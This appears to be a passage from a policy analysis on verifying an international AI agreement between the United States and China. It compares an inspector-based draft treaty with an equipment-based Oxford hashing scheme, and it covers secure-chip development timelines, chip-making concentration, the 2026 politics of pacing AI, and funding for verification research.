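For a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, inspectors representing the United States and China would both have to be in the building and approve the run in writing. The Technical Body's staff could read all the code and, under supervision, the data, but inspectors could not remove any storage devices. The code could use only methods on an approved list, which would also protect developers somewhat because code built from known methods contains fewer secrets.

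If the Technical Body decided that it could not tell what some chips were doing, their operator would have to switch them off, and inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off. The verifier would therefore never have to accept a site it could not check, and the owner would pay for the delay. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents costs $3.5 billion at the price Epoch AI estimated for the Chester data centre. If chips last four years, each year of shutdown would waste about $875 million of equipment, which would give owners a strong reason to help develop better tools.

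Those tools would gradually make verification less intrusive. Reliable monitoring devices would reduce the number of inspectors and idle chips. Secure chips might eventually let verifiers monitor clusters remotely, so owners would no longer have to gather them in one place. Scher and colleagues estimate that secure hardware would take two to five years to develop. Retrofitting old chips would take another one to two years if states were already tracking them, while waiting for new chips to spread might take four. If work had begun in late 2025, retrofits would be in place between late 2028 and late 2032, and new chips between late 2031 and late 2034.

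The draft offers military and intelligence sites more automated checks and less access for foreigners, but the automated checks do not exist yet. In the first years, such a site would have to admit inspectors or switch off its chips.

China and the United States could also each block inspections on their own territory. A state would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours of the Executive Council's call for an inspection, but the Council could make that call only by consensus. Each of the two countries could veto the Technical Body's decisions as well, apparently including a decision that its own chips were unverifiable. In such cases, the draft relies on intelligence agencies to expose violations, and on sanctions or, as a last resort, military force to stop them.

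AI progress has weakened one of the draft's assumptions. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence substantially. By July 2026 the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, according to *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from AI company employees. If the companies are right, inspectors would have to check whether anyone is training a new model and also what people ask models to do, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder to check.

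### The Oxford scheme

In their July 2025 Oxford report, Harack and colleagues rely on equipment instead. They think inspectors could start comparatively quickly, but they would not base an agreement on inspectors alone, because people can be unreliable and can leak secrets.

They designed the scheme for difficult conditions. They assume that developers can train large models across many small data centres, that algorithms improve rapidly, and that armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, which a treaty may also have to cover.

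The scheme has four steps:

1. Equipment in each data centre hashes the code, weights and other data that the chips use.
2. The prover later loads the original data into a neutral data centre, which both sides have built and guard together.
3. A computer there confirms that the data match the hashes, then checks them against the agreed rules and runs the verifier's secret tests.
4. The computer reports the verdict, and neither side sees the other's data.

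The hashes could come from the confidential computing features of existing chips or from purpose-built network equipment. Harack and colleagues suggest using both, so that a flaw in one would not ruin the whole system.

| | MIRI draft | Oxford scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Main source of evidence at first | Inspectors on site | Verification equipment |
| What a rival learns | Site layouts, and the code of medium-sized training runs | Hashes and verdicts |
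| If the tools are not ready | Operators switch the chips off | States cannot verify rules on data-centre computing |
| Likely start | Within months | After a few years of serious effort |

The neutral data centre is the hardest part to build, because nobody knows how to make a powerful computer that rival states would both trust. States would also have to agree on where to put it, since the host might seize it if the agreement collapsed. Cankaya's sealed room with three rival computers could replace the data centre for some checks.

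The two plans could be used one after the other. Inspectors could supervise the chips while engineers built the Oxford equipment, and most of the inspectors could leave once it worked. The equipment would still need guarding, and both plans would need a search for hidden chips.

### Work that takes years in sequence

In a crisis, a government could train inspectors, order cameras and change network cables within months. Other work has to be done in sequence, so a larger budget later would not recover all the lost time.

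Secure hardware is the clearest case of work that should be done in order, because testers need a prototype and factories should wait for the testers to finish. Scher and Thiergart expect a trusted computing site to take one to six years, and it also needs mutual vetting. One government can build a prototype alone, which would leave less to do once a rival was ready to take part.

Chip tracking is quick to set up but covers few of the chips sold before it starts. At recent growth rates, chips sold after late 2026 will make up about 84% of all the AI computing power sold by late 2028. A custody register opened now would record those chips from the factory onwards. If governments waited two years, they would have to trace them all through old sales records and searches.

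Model weights need protection before an agreement begins, because inspectors cannot recover every copy of a stolen file. A stolen model capable of AI research would remain useful on a small hidden cluster. Ansari points out that nobody can recall openly released models either.

Governments also have to decide what they want to verify. Amodo explains that some tools can check several rules, while others can check only one claim, such as that certain chips only run finished models. Its engineers are asking companies and governments which claims matter most.

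### Will chip-making stay concentrated long enough?

Ansari argues that time is also short because governments' leverage over AI chips will weaken. A few companies make nearly all advanced AI chips, so a few governments can insist on a new security feature. In Ansari's pessimistic scenario this leverage weakens by about 2032, and in the optimistic one by about 2036, as more countries build chip factories and training spreads across smaller sites.

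Ansari uses estimates by Aarne, Fist and Withers that development and deployment would together take five and a half to eight years. Work that started when Ansari's paper appeared in April 2026 would finish between late 2031 and spring 2034. The fastest path would barely meet the pessimistic date, and the slowest would miss it by about two years. With a two-year delay, the slowest path would finish in 2036, leaving almost no margin even in the optimistic scenario.

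The dates 2032 and 2036 are scenarios, though, and the evidence behind them conflicts. Ansari cites one study that describes Chinese chip-making as generations behind in key areas, another that finds Chinese chips approaching recent Western designs, and a third that puts self-sufficiency "years if not decades away". The four years allowed for deployment may also be too long, given how quickly new chips have been displacing old ones. Allowing two years instead would put the finish between late 2029 and spring 2032.

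The concentration of chip manufacturing also matters less if China joins the treaty. The United States and its allies need that concentration to impose a feature on chips sold to an unwilling China. Under a treaty, China could order its own factories to add the feature and let inspectors in, and the inspectors could handle a few more factories. Factories in countries outside the treaty would be a greater danger. Ansari's argument is therefore a good reason to start early, but it does not establish a deadline.

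### Development times and forecasts of AI

Forecasts of AI progress also vary widely. *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* (2026), by Tom Milton, who runs Amodo, quotes two company leaders at the World Economic Forum. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thought extremely powerful AI could be one to two years away, while he said Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind put it at five to ten. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median dates for AI that can automate AI research range from 2028 to 2033.

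If Amodei's forecast is right, an agreement would have to rely on inspectors, cameras, slow cables and perhaps a few early devices. If powerful AI took ten years, the longest of these forecasts, engineers would probably have time to develop secure chips and perhaps to replace a design that failed. The date when work on the tools starts matters most if powerful AI arrives between these two extremes, because the experts' range of 2028 to 2033 almost coincides with the period when retrofits could be ready. Little would be lost by starting early if AI turned out to be slow, and a late start could leave the tools unfinished if it was fast.

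AI could speed up verification research too. Suppose a device needs 18 months of design, 18 months of adversarial testing and 12 months of manufacturing and installation, or four years in all. If AI made design ten times faster, the total would fall to about 32 months. If AI also halved the testing time, it would fall to about 23 months. Manufacturing and installation would then take more than half the time, and AI would probably shorten those steps less.

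The gain is plausible, since AI agents can already write and check large amounts of verification software. But each state would want to examine a device that its rival's AI had designed. The same AI could also find ways to defeat the device, and could improve training algorithms so that smaller hidden clusters became useful. Faster research would therefore help most if states slowed other AI work while they developed the verification tools.

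### The politics of 2026

In 2026, people inside the AI companies began to ask for such tools. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported the release of the letter *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July. The number of signatories later reached 1,171 and included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They want it to be possible to slow development, but they do not specify when that should happen.

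In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably, as Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. Karpf agreed that the race was dangerous but questioned whether the industry should police itself, pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

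*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation in November. Companies would have to assess risks, allow outside testing and admit evaluators to their laboratories, and the government could block dangerous training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would shape the rules for their own benefit.

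Evaluators inside laboratories would gain experience that treaty inspectors now lack, but an American law would give China no evidence about American companies. The 90-day waits would also add little time for building tools, since about 12 of them would be needed to gain three years. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, so a longer slowdown would need China's participation.

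After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control".

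These steps resemble the early stages of the six-stage path Scher and colleagues describe. In the second stage, officials set up secure channels, tell each other in confidence where their main data centres are, and give notice of very large training runs. In the third, they test verification methods together while negotiating limits. A channel for incidents is only a small part of this path. Inspectors also could not check a promise of human control until the governments defined what human control meant.

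### Who pays for verification research

Milton estimates that the world has spent less than £15 million on technical research into verifying international AI agreements, and perhaps only £5–10 million. He counts about 15 full-time engineers and fewer than a dozen projects. He acknowledges that his company would benefit from more funding, and his estimate could not include secret government work. But the estimate is consistent with the small grants and pilots that others have described.

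Funding comes from several small sources. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency paid for a study of secure enclosures, philanthropic funders offer grants, and a government-funded institute is hosting Lucid Computing's test servers. No government has publicly announced a programme large enough to build and test a complete system.

£15 million is about $20 million (at roughly $1.33 to the pound), near the bottom of the $10–100 million that Petrie and Aarne proposed for FlexHEG alone. Their programme would also need 50 to 90 person-years of work, which would take all 15 engineers three to six years even if they did nothing else.

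Milton wants Britain's AI Security Institute to set up a verification team, fund outside groups and organise joint experiments with other governments in 2027. He argues that even a £10 million project would put Britain at the front of the field. The institute could begin by trying to disguise training as inference in Amodo's pilot, a test that would need no outside funding.

### Would states that neglect the tools admit inspectors?

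A sceptic could object that a government unwilling to spend £10 million on research is unlikely to let a rival's inspectors into its data centres. Admitting inspectors is a far greater concession, because it exposes secrets and restricts what the government can do. The plan to begin with inspectors would then fail for the same reason the tools haven't been built, which is that governments are unwilling to act.

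Milton blames the lack of funding on a bystander effect, in which companies and governments each wait for someone else to go first. If he is right, budgets are small because officials have not paid much attention to inspections, which is less discouraging than if they had considered inspections and rejected them.

A crisis could also quickly make governments more willing to accept inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union sent inspectors to each other's long-secret missile bases seven months after signing the INF Treaty. A serious AI accident might make governments similarly willing to open data centres to inspectors, but they could not build and test verification devices in seven months. Scher and colleagues therefore want measures ready before world leaders decide to act.

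This reply justifies funding research now, but it does not show that inspectors would be welcome. A crisis might make rivals more suspicious, especially if each blamed the other, or it might come only after a dangerous model had spread. Governments can prepare for either reaction without a rival's consent by practising inspections at their own data centres, as Britain did at its own sensitive weapons sites in 1988–1990. They could learn which secrets an inspector would see and use the results to design less intrusive checks, which a reluctant government might be more willing to accept.
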